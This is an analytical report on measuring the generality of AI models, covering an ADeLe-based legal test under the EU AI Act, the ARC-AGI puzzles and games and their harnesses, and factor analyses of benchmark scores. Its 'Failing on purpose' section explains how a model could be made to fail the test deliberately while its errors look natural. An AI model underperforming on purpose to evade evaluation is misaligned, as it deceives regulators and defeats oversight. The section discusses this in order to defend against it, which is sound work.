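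The choice of average matters much less. Geometric and harmonic means, which penalise uneven performance, lower most of these scores by less than 0.1 because the models did about equally well in all four domains.

On these figures, a pass mark of 3.0 would be easier to defend than 4.0. No model scored between 2.85 and 3.63, so the same eight models would pass at any mark in that gap, whereas 4.0 falls in the middle of a cluster of scores. But even a mark of 3.0 would exclude GPT-3.5-Turbo, which ran the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, when people were already using it for many kinds of work.

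The results conflict even more with Recital 98's marker of a billion parameters. Every model in the table whose size is public reaches it, including Babbage-002, which answered only 10 per cent of the questions correctly. No sensible pass mark on the average would classify the models as the recital does. The compute threshold has a similar problem. With 175 billion parameters, Davinci-002 would have passed 10²³ FLOP after about 95 billion training tokens, fewer than a third of the 300 billion that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Yet its average was 0.90, and Zhou and colleagues note that it often repeated the question instead of answering it.

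The behavioural test is clearly better at identifying models that lack general competence. Davinci-002 had only been trained to continue text, and hardly anyone would call it competent at a wide range of tasks. A few hundred questions can show this, even though a count of parameters or operations can't.

### Ability, size and training compute

Within the LLaMA family, larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank. Going from 1 to 3 billion parameters added 0.74 to the average, while going from 90 to 405 billion added only 0.10. Across families, size predicts scores poorly. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model came within 0.05 of LLaMA-3.1-405B, which is 58 times as large, and the distilled 14-billion-parameter model scored higher than LLaMA-3.1-405B.

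Part of the reason is that the distilled models learned from a stronger model. Zhou and colleagues also let the distilled models and OpenAI's o1 models write up to 16,384 tokens per question, including their reasoning, but limited the others to 2,000. Some of the gap may therefore come from computation used to answer the questions, which training compute doesn't include. Burden and colleagues recommend fixed test conditions, and a legal test would need to specify the token limit because changing it could affect whether a model meets the threshold.

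They also plotted ability against estimated training compute for the LLaMA and distilled models, and concluded that some abilities appear at lower compute than others. The compute figures can't be right, because the axis labels end at 10²² FLOP. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 405 billion parameters would reach that after only about 4 billion tokens. Meta reported training LLaMA-3.1-405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 4,000 times as much. If the chart were right, all nine models would fall below the Commission's 10²³ threshold.

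The mistake doesn't affect the ability scores, which come from the models' answers, or the comparison with parameter counts. But it makes the chart unreliable for converting between ability levels and amounts of compute, and the claim about which abilities appear first needs checking against corrected figures.

### What a level means in human terms

The pass marks of 3.0, 4.0 and 4.5 are points on ADeLe's own scale, which its designers meant to reflect how rare a level of performance is among people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, give the rule of thumb as a formula:

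level = log₁₀(√10 ÷ p)

Here p is the share of the world's population who would answer a problem correctly. At level 4, p is about 0.0003, or one person in 3,200. To reach a pass mark of 4.0, a model would have to solve half of the problems at this level, which is far beyond ordinary competence.

Burden and colleagues also suggest, as an example, a "human-normed score of 50%". If that means a difficulty that half of all people can manage, the formula puts it at level 0.8, and 14 of the 15 models would pass, even Davinci-002. The study's other suggested threshold is more than three levels higher, and only four models would pass it.

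Measuring human performance properly would help, but Burden and colleagues did not do it for the scores in their table. They think a few hundred questions per domain would be enough and suggest recruiting people online. At the lower levels, a few dozen answers per question give a reasonable estimate. At the top of the scale, where perhaps one person in 100,000 succeeds, an examiner might need to test 100,000 people to see a single correct answer. For those levels, they propose extrapolating from easier questions or testing experts on the hardest ones. This problem matters less for a legal test, because a sensible pass mark for general-purpose AI would be low on the scale, where each question needs only a few dozen answers.

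Someone also has to decide which people to measure. Scientists would do much better than the general public on a scientific reasoning question, so the same model could look weak compared with scientists but strong compared with the public. Burden and colleagues recommend a reference group with a consistent level of education and expertise, but they don't say which group to use.

Romero and colleagues, including two of the framework's four authors, looked for a cheaper way. They took published results from school tests and other assessments and asked language models to estimate how the world's population would do on each question. To check the method, they gave the models one group's results, such as those of younger people, and asked for an estimate of the results for everyone who had taken the test.

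On a set of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren, they were off by 12 to 16. They correlated with the true figures at between 0.5 and 0.7, compared with 0.83 for the groups' own unadjusted results, so the language models' adjustments seem to have made the estimates worse there. Estimating results for all of humanity requires much more extrapolation, and nobody has the data to check those estimates.

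The estimates may be unreliable, but they suggest that the scales don't match. Each extra level is supposed to cut the share of people who succeed by a factor of ten. Romero and colleagues put the factor at about 17 for attention and about 1 for comprehension. From level 1 to level 4, the share of people who succeed would then fall by a factor of about 5,000 for attention and hardly at all for comprehension. Attention and comprehension are two of the four domains in the legal test, so averaging their levels as if they were equal would combine scores measured in different units.

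### Whether four domains measure generality

The legal test uses none of ADeLe's five knowledge scales, which favours small reasoning models over large ones that know more. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge scores depend mostly on a model's size and fall when developers distil it into a smaller one. Reasoning scores rise when developers train a model to think at length before answering. If the test had included knowledge, LLaMA-3.1-405B might well have beaten the 14-billion-parameter model.

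The test leaves out knowledge, although a company that wants help with tax law, medicine and engine repair needs a model with some knowledge of each, or at least enough to search for the right information. There is a case for this omission, since a model can look facts up. The test also leaves out planning, which matters a great deal for the AI agents of 2026 because they carry out long tasks in many steps. ADeLe's questions mostly require a single answer. Burden and colleagues wanted a test that would stay relevant for about two years, but agents have improved so quickly that this part may already need revising.

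The current test also can't assess some models that the law can cover, such as those that make images or video from text, because ADeLe contains only text questions. Burden and colleagues say each model should be given tests suited to its medium. Somebody would have to write those tests, and it's unclear how an image generator would demonstrate logical reasoning.

Scientific models are harder to classify. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns a model that designs proteins, points out that the Act never defines "significant generality" or says whether a wide range of tasks within one field is enough. ESM3 would probably fail the second step of the proposed test, because it works with biological data and can't follow instructions for unrelated tasks. Someone who thinks that many distinct biological tasks add up to generality would say the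 test is built on the disputed assumption that one field isn't enough.

The test also somewhat confuses breadth with strength. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparison of national rules, describes generality as the range of tasks a model performs, "rather than capability relative to contemporaries". A model can get a high average by doing a few things extremely well. Burden and colleagues used pass marks between 3 and 4 in their experiment partly to limit how many models would count as general-purpose, so the result depends on what other models could do in 2025. A low pass mark in each of many domains would fit the Act's wording better than a high pass mark in four domains, and would be less likely to exclude a model like GPT-4o.

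Burden and colleagues consider a rule of this kind, under which a model must reach the pass mark in at least three of the four domains. This allows for one weak domain, which they think even the best models could realistically have. Their experiment, however, used six scales, with two for the comprehension and expression domain, two for reasoning, and one for each of the others. If each scale counts once, the first two domains get twice as much weight as the others, so even a rule this simple depends on how one divides abilities.

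### Failing on purpose

A company that wants to avoid the Act's obligations has a reason to make its model do badly on this test. Zhou and colleagues warn that a provider could use the published rubrics to choose which questions its model gets wrong, so that the mistakes look natural. For example, the model could answer everything up to level 3 and then get steadily worse, and its curve would look like that of a weaker model.

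Providers are most tempted to lower a model's score deliberately when it is just above the pass mark, because a small drop is enough to bring it below. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model scored 4.13. If the four domains count equally, its provider could get it below 4.0 by lowering its score in one domain by 0.6. The published averages have no margins of error, so a regulator couldn't easily tell a deliberate drop of that size from chance.

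The stricter averages make this kind of evasion easier. A harmonic mean is a useful check on a company that claims to have built AGI, but it helps a company that wants a low score. A model with ability levels of 5, 5, 5 and 1 has an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5, so its provider would need to weaken it in only one domain. Under the three-out-of-four rule, the provider would have to weaken it in two, which is harder to hide in a product that customers pay for.

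Burden and colleagues recommend rewording questions, updating them regularly and controlling access to the tests. They also want the data sets and code to be public so that others can repeat the results, which conflicts with keeping the questions secret. An examiner could resolve this by publishing the rubrics and some sample questions but keeping the real questions private. The examiner could also send the questions through an ordinary customer account. The provider would then have trouble recognising the test, and if it made the model fail on purpose, it would give customers bad answers too.

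### The companion proposal for the most advanced models

A second study in the same series, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), covers the Act's higher tier, general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. One ground for placing a model in this tier is that it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The study suggests measuring these with ordinary benchmarks. Its example uses more than 30 models and four benchmarks, which cover questions from many academic subjects, graduate-level science, competition mathematics and short programming tasks.

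Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. An examiner then calculates this combined score for a new model and compares it with a reference model's. If the new model does badly on individual benchmarks, the examiner can skip the rest to save effort.

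Unlike ADeLe, the combined score uses weights that come from a particular set of models and benchmarks, so they can change when either does. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that these sets are volatile and that nobody has fully shown what the score means. They suggest that an expert group could oversee the choice of benchmarks, and they recommend updating the benchmarks, reference model and threshold every six months to keep up with rapid developments in AI. A relative measure is easier to justify here than in a test of generality, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

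Their example uses GPT-4o as the reference model, though they stress that the authorities should choose. With GPT-4o as the reference, the test would cover far too many models by late 2026, since even fairly small ones now outperform it. The two studies' example thresholds also conflict. GPT-4o sets the standard for systemic risk in one study but falls below the 4.0 threshold for being general-purpose in the other, and under the Act only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk. Both thresholds are illustrations, but a regulator who adopted them together would have to resolve this contradiction.

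### Where the proposal stands

The Commission's guidelines rely first on compute and leave benchmarks for possible later use. Burden and colleagues' proposal has since gained academic standing. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference lists a 2025 version titled *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*. According to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* page, *Nature* published the ADeLe paper in April 2026.

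Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the proposal and worked on the "anytime" intelligence test in 2010, reports on his website that he has joined the AI Office's scientific panel. The panel can alert the Commission to models that may pose systemic risk.

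## Puzzles designed to be unfamiliar: ARC-AGI and how it was solved

A high test score may come from practice on similar questions, so it is weak evidence of how a system will do on tasks outside the test. Learning an unfamiliar task from a few examples is stronger evidence, because a system that can learn one new task may be able to learn others.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, and in 2019 he built a test on this idea. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, is a collection of puzzles that take almost no knowledge to solve and that nobody should be able to practise for. He later started the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop. The foundation has released two harder versions, runs yearly competitions and tests new models as they come out. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored above 95 per cent on all three versions, according to ARC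 Prize's *Results*.

### A grid puzzle, step by step

In the first two versions, a puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. Each pair shows a grid before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which a language model usually receives as digits (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

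In an invented example, the first pair's "before" picture shows the outline of a green square and a single red cell in the corner of the grid. In the "after" picture, the inside of the square is red, so the rule might be "fill squares with red". In the second pair, the outline is blue and L-shaped, the single cell is yellow, and the inside turns yellow. So the shape doesn't matter, and the filling takes its colour from the single cell. The third pair has two outlines, and only the one without a gap is filled. The test grid has three outlines, one of them with a gap, and a pink cell in the corner. The solver must reproduce the whole grid, with pink inside the two closed outlines and nothing else changed.

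Most people would do this without noticing the steps. They only need to understand that cells can form an object and that an object can have an inside. Chollet and colleagues call this "core knowledge" and say that children typically acquire it before age four. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one doesn't solve the next.

Two people who tried the first version's private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles often combine several rules. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version.

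### How models caught up on the first two versions

Language models did very badly on these puzzles for years. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. It differed from GPT-4o mainly in reasoning at length before it answered. Scores were lower at first on ARC-AGI-2, but by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2 per cent on it and 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1.

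The foundation thinks these gains are partly real. Reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat different from the ones they trained on, which earlier models could not. But the foundation also thinks developers, deliberately or not, had given the models a lot of practice. A developer can have a model invent and solve new grid puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After a few million rounds, a secret test puzzle may closely resemble something the model has already practised.

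Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. When the foundation sent it grids of digits without mentioning ARC or any colours, its reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC's colour code does. Chollet and colleagues say they can't work out how much this exposure helped its score.

### Games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, was meant to be harder to prepare for. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo key and mouse clicks. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win and how to submit a move.

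In the game cd82, the player dips a container in paint to reproduce a target pattern shown in the top left corner. One key turns the container and another dips it. Which side gets painted depends on the way the container faces, so the player has to alternate between turning and dipping. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 played the game. The model had identified the key that turns the container by its fourth move and had seen the paint by its sixth, but it never connected the two and scored zero. GPT-5.5 misidentified the same game as a simulation of falling sand.

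To make the games new, the designers used no letters, numbers or recognisable objects such as keys. They also compared games in pairs. If one program could solve both and still be half as long as two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar. They designed the levels after the easy first one so that a player pressing keys at random shouldn't win. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly work in different ways, so practising on the public ones should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

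A system earns a score for each level it completes:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the human figure is 10 moves and the AI needs 20, it gets 25 per cent. If it needs 100, it gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more because they require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first. An AI can score up to 115 per cent on a level, so very efficient play on one level can make up for slightly wasteful play on another, but its score for the whole game cannot exceed 100 per cent.

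To save money, the foundation stops a run once the system has used five times the human number of moves on a level. It says this has a negligible effect on scores, since by then the system could earn only 4 per cent on that level. This seems to understate the effect, because a stopped run never reaches the later levels, which carry most of the weight. A system that is slow to learn at first could therefore lose much more.

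### What the human figure means

To compare the models with people, the foundation tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco. Each came for a 90-minute session and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. They played each game once, for up to 30 minutes, and got no more instruction than the models did. Altogether they made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

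When the foundation says, as it often does, that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. The foundation revised or dropped games that didn't meet this standard, so the 100 per cent figure was guaranteed in advance. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42 per cent. All ten players finished one of the games, but only two of 14 finished another.

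The "human moves" in the formula are the median for each level among players who completed it. On a hard level, that might be only four or five of the ten who started. (The foundation originally used the second-best player, but a single lucky run could then set the standard.) A score of 100 per cent is therefore well above what a typical person would get. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average tester would score about 48 per cent on the public games.

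### From half a per cent to 100

The best score at launch was 0.5 per cent, and a model reached 100 per cent less than eight months later. Understanding this rise requires knowing about the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember. The foundation now reports results for both a standard harness, which is the same for every company, and a "provider adapter", which uses the memory features each company built for its own model.

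| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

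The scores in the last three rows come from ARC Prize's list of results and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's list has one score per model and no note of the harness. The July scores almost certainly belong in the standard column, because the foundation began reporting both harnesses in September. Part of the list's jump from 30 to nearly 100 per cent in six weeks therefore comes from a change of harness. On the standard harness alone, scores still rose from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent, which is extremely fast for a test that was supposed to take longer to solve than its predecessors.

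### The argument over memory

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) appeared on 29 July, three weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent. OpenAI was puzzled because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a *Pokémon* game. Its staff read through the attempts and found two problems with the harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and short notes. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

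OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises the older part of a long session instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The new score was ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

The foundation had deliberately kept its harness bare. It argued that a future AGI wouldn't need outside help designed for a particular task, and that scores achieved with such help measure the designer's cleverness. It also cited an experiment in which it took a harness that researchers at Duke University had built while looking at three of the public games, and tried it on the rest. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and stayed at 0 on another. Neither game was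 among the three the researchers had worked from. The foundation concluded that such gains don't carry over to unseen games, but the first result is itself a very large gain on an unseen game.

OpenAI's two settings are also a different sort of help, because they contain no hints about grids or games and anyone who uses ChatGPT gets them. The human testers also remembered what they were thinking from one move to the next.

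In September the foundation adopted both approaches. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness shows how models compare under identical, minimal conditions, in which each model decides what to write down for later. The foundation still believes an AGI should be able to win that way. The adapter shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it, and what the model carries from move to move includes reasoning that the foundation can't read.

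The adapter's figure is more relevant to anyone deciding what a product can do, because it is closer to what customers use. The standard figure is better for comparing companies, but it isn't entirely neutral. On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 per cent with its reasoning effort set to "none" but only 17.5 per cent at "low", possibly because a model with no private reasoning thinks in its visible replies instead, which the standard harness keeps. With the adapter, the setting hardly mattered, and Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level of effort.

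### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and on average it needed about half as many. Before the launch, the foundation had expected that an AI would probably still need many more moves than people, even on games it could solve.

The foundation now says that leading models almost always either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people do. Astra's notes give some idea of how it succeeds. It invented a shorthand, close to algebra, for where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. In a separate test where the foundation let it write and run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then others to handle combat and predict where the guards would walk.

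This is about the strongest behavioural evidence so far that a model can learn something unfamiliar, since a system that only guessed would use far more moves. But the comparison favours the models in one respect, because the scoring doesn't penalise thinking and they could do a great deal of it. The human players had a time limit and earned money for each game they finished, so pressing a key to see what happened often made more sense than stopping to think. Astra was also much more expensive. Its run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each game they finished.

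### Systems built to solve ARC

A system can also do well on these tests without being able to do anything else. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a blog post by mvakde, describes training a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The network learned from the worked examples in about a thousand puzzles, including the puzzles it was tested on, but it never saw the answers it was asked to find. It solved 44 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

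A card of that type can do perhaps 400 trillion operations a second, so the whole run can't have used much more than 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about one 50,000th of the European Commission's threshold for general-purpose AI. The network can't process language, but it solved 44 per cent of its puzzles, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, scored 5 per cent.

The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4o, because public puzzles tend to be easier than the private ones. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that another small specialised model, whose makers claimed 41 per cent on the public set, scored 32 per cent on hidden puzzles. Even with a similar drop, the gap here would still be very large.

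Another specialised system, a network in the 2025 competition with only 76,000 parameters, learned only from the puzzle it was solving, which took about 20 minutes per puzzle. It solved 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules that reproduce the examples. It scored 13 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle.

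The same is true of the games. A small network won a preview competition in the summer of 2025 by learning which actions would change the picture and trying them repeatedly. It scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. When the full set, with different games, came out in March 2026, every leading language model scored below 1 per cent.

The ARC Prize 2026 results, which the foundation released on 4 December, are harder to classify. Entries had to run offline on limited hardware. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25 per cent, up from a winning score of 24 per cent a year earlier. Three other teams also passed the 85 per cent target. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent, so that track's $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

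At least some of the top entries were general language models inside custom software. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which he compressed but did not train on the test games. For the games, his agents tested their guesses with short bursts of moves, then saved the confirmed and rejected rules in files for later use. They scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, running for nine hours on one graphics card. ARC Prize (2026), announcing a mid-year award to Tufa Labs, reported that the team's hand-made tools had made its language model perform worse, and that the model did better when it improvised its own code.

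Scores on the 25 public games deserve the least weight. The agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) cleared 143 of their 183 levels and matched or beat the human figure on two thirds of those. That may be a real achievement, but the foundation has published a program that gets 100 per cent on the same games by replaying human players' actions.

### What a pass shows

ARC-AGI alone can't identify general-purpose AI. A general-purpose model can fail it, as GPT-4o did, and a system that can do nothing else can score respectably. A pass is good evidence that a system can learn new things if nobody prepared it for the test, but if someone spent a year preparing it, the pass may mostly reflect that person's ability.

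An examiner with black-box access can easily identify the extreme cases. Mvakde's network, for example, would fail if asked to translate a sentence. A general model that has also had a lot of practice on similar puzzles is much harder to recognise, because it can translate the sentence too.

Some recent models do well on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but poorly on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7 per cent on the puzzles and 2.55 per cent on the games. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 and 5.81 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher than Inkling on the puzzles, at 83.9 per cent, but it scored 72.4 per cent on the games. If the grid puzzles measured a general ability to learn, one would expect the three models' scores on the games to be much closer.

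One explanation is practice. Grid puzzles are easy to generate in bulk and easy to check, so a developer can raise that score without improving much else. Mvakde draws a similar conclusion from ARC-AGI-2, on which models that had done well on the first version did badly, even though the format was the same. But the games also require exploration and a long memory, which a model might lack even if it reasons well about grids. The harness could also explain part of the gap, because a model might do far worse when tested without its own memory features. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

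The same doubt applies to Astra. By the time Astra was tested, the format had been public for more than a year and people and machines had played over a million games. Outsiders can't see whether OpenAI trained it on games of this kind. The foundation's policy is to discount scores that come from targeting the test, but it can't inspect the training data either. Still, practice is unlikely to fully explain the results, because the secret games were designed to differ from the public ones, and Astra nearly always solved them in fewer moves than the people who solved them.

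A test like this is most informative when it's new. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but got 7.8 per cent on the games, and the contrast exposed weaknesses in the model or its harness that another year of grid puzzles would have missed. A regulator could get some of the same benefit without building 135 games. It could commission a few dozen small tasks in an unpublished format, use them once on every model at the same time, and let each model keep its normal memory.

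### Why the foundation doesn't call it AGI

The foundation says that Astra represents "meaningful progress towards generalization" but that it isn't claiming the model is AGI. It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. As mvakde points out, the foundation also announced that harder test before models had saturated ARC-AGI-2.

Its reasons concern what the games leave out. Every game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Real work often lacks these features. People may disagree about the goal, or it may change halfway through, and sometimes no one can be sure whether the work succeeded. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 135 small games cover few of those skills.

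In December 2024, Chollet proposed a different criterion. He said AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This avoids relying on any one test, but it is hard to apply. If nobody can think of such a task, that might mean none exists, or only that nobody has looked hard enough. The criterion also gives the people who look for these tasks a lot of influence over whether AGI is judged to have arrived.

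Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, to test whether AI can come up with new ideas and not just apply known ones. The foundation has also said it is exploring how to evaluate AI that improves itself. An advantage of the earlier versions was that untrained people could solve them, so a machine's failure pointed to something that people have and it lacked. A test of invention may not have this advantage, because most people rarely invent anything, and a machine that failed might still be as inventive as most people.

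## What patterns across many scores reveal, including about hidden scale

People who do well on one test tend to do well on others. If the same is true of AI models, an examiner could test a model on a few tasks and make a fair guess about how it would do on the rest. Researchers now have scores for hundreds of models, which is enough to check whether this pattern holds. Some have also tried to use a model's answers to estimate figures its developer keeps secret, such as its size.

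### How scores can move together

Here are five invented models with percentage scores on three tests.

| Model | Law | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| B | 35 | 50 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| D | 65 | 65 | 80 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 65 |

The correlation is 0.9 between law and mathematics, 0.8 between law and coding, and 0.6 between mathematics and coding. Principal component analysis, which Hobbhahn and colleagues used to combine benchmarks, gives law a weight of 0.62, mathematics 0.57 and coding 0.54, so the combined score is close to a plain average. This combined score, called the first component, accounts for 85 per cent of the variance, a measure of how much the scores differ. The second component, which captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, accounts for 14 per cent and mostly separates models that are better at mathematics from models that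 are better at coding.

Factor analysis, the method behind the CHC theory of human abilities, goes further. It treats what the scores have in common as the effect of hidden factors, and assumes that each test also measures something of its own.

### What researchers found in language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was an early analysis of patterns across many scores, three years before Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much larger sample from a public leaderboard. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) looked at models before their developers had trained them to follow instructions. More recent analyses include Epoch AI's *Benchmark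 Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% for three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for one general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% for the first component |
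| Epoch AI | – | drawn from 39 | about 50% for the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% for one factor |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% for the first component |

Scores on different tests correlate even more strongly across models than across people. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's sample of models, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in scores.

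The size of the common component depends heavily on the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and the three knowledge tests among them correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. Epoch AI's benchmarks are more varied, ranging from graduate-level science to video and operating a computer, and their first component is the smallest in the table.

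Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text). The three were positively correlated, and with only 29 models the statistical fit was poor. Still, models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on the language modelling one, which shouldn't happen if a single ability explained all the scores. *ADELE technical blog*, a commentary on the ADeLe method, attributes the conflict between one-factor and three-factor findings to the studies' choice of tests and models.

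Epoch AI also found a second component, though it was only borderline significant. Models score high on it when they do well on agentic tasks, which involve carrying out many steps on a computer, but less well on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". This pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

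### A single scale for all models

Most models have never taken most tests, which makes simple averages misleading. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by estimating the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together. Suppose model X scores 70 per cent on an easy test and model Y scores 30 per cent on a hard one. They have no test in common, but model Z scored 60 per cent on the easy test and 10 per cent on the hard one. Y beat Z by 20 points and X beat Z by 10, and points are harder to gain near the bottom of a scale, so Y is probably the more capable model.

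*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index. A model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, along a curve of the same shape as ADeLe's. The study estimates difficulty from the scores, whereas ADeLe uses written rubrics. It used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On its capability scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI has since expanded the index to 41 benchmarks.

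A single number for each model predicts its benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions explained 71 per cent of the variation on average. Some of the errors were systematic. For example, Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that used images.

The scale has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where a gain from 115 to 130 needn't be the same amount of intelligence as a gain from 85 to 100. The scale also depends on how tasks are divided into benchmarks, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Most importantly for a regulator, a high rank can't establish that a model is general, because the index is estimated on the assumption that one number is enough to summarize a model's capability.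 The index can still rank models already known to be general.

### Whether the common component is a general ability

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, a model's abilities are separate and developers have to work on each of them, which they do because customers want them all. A model's scores in law and coding could still rise together in a contingent world, because a large training budget could pay for improvements in both. Rich countries similarly tend to have both good roads and good hospitals because they can afford both, even though building roads doesn't improve medical care.

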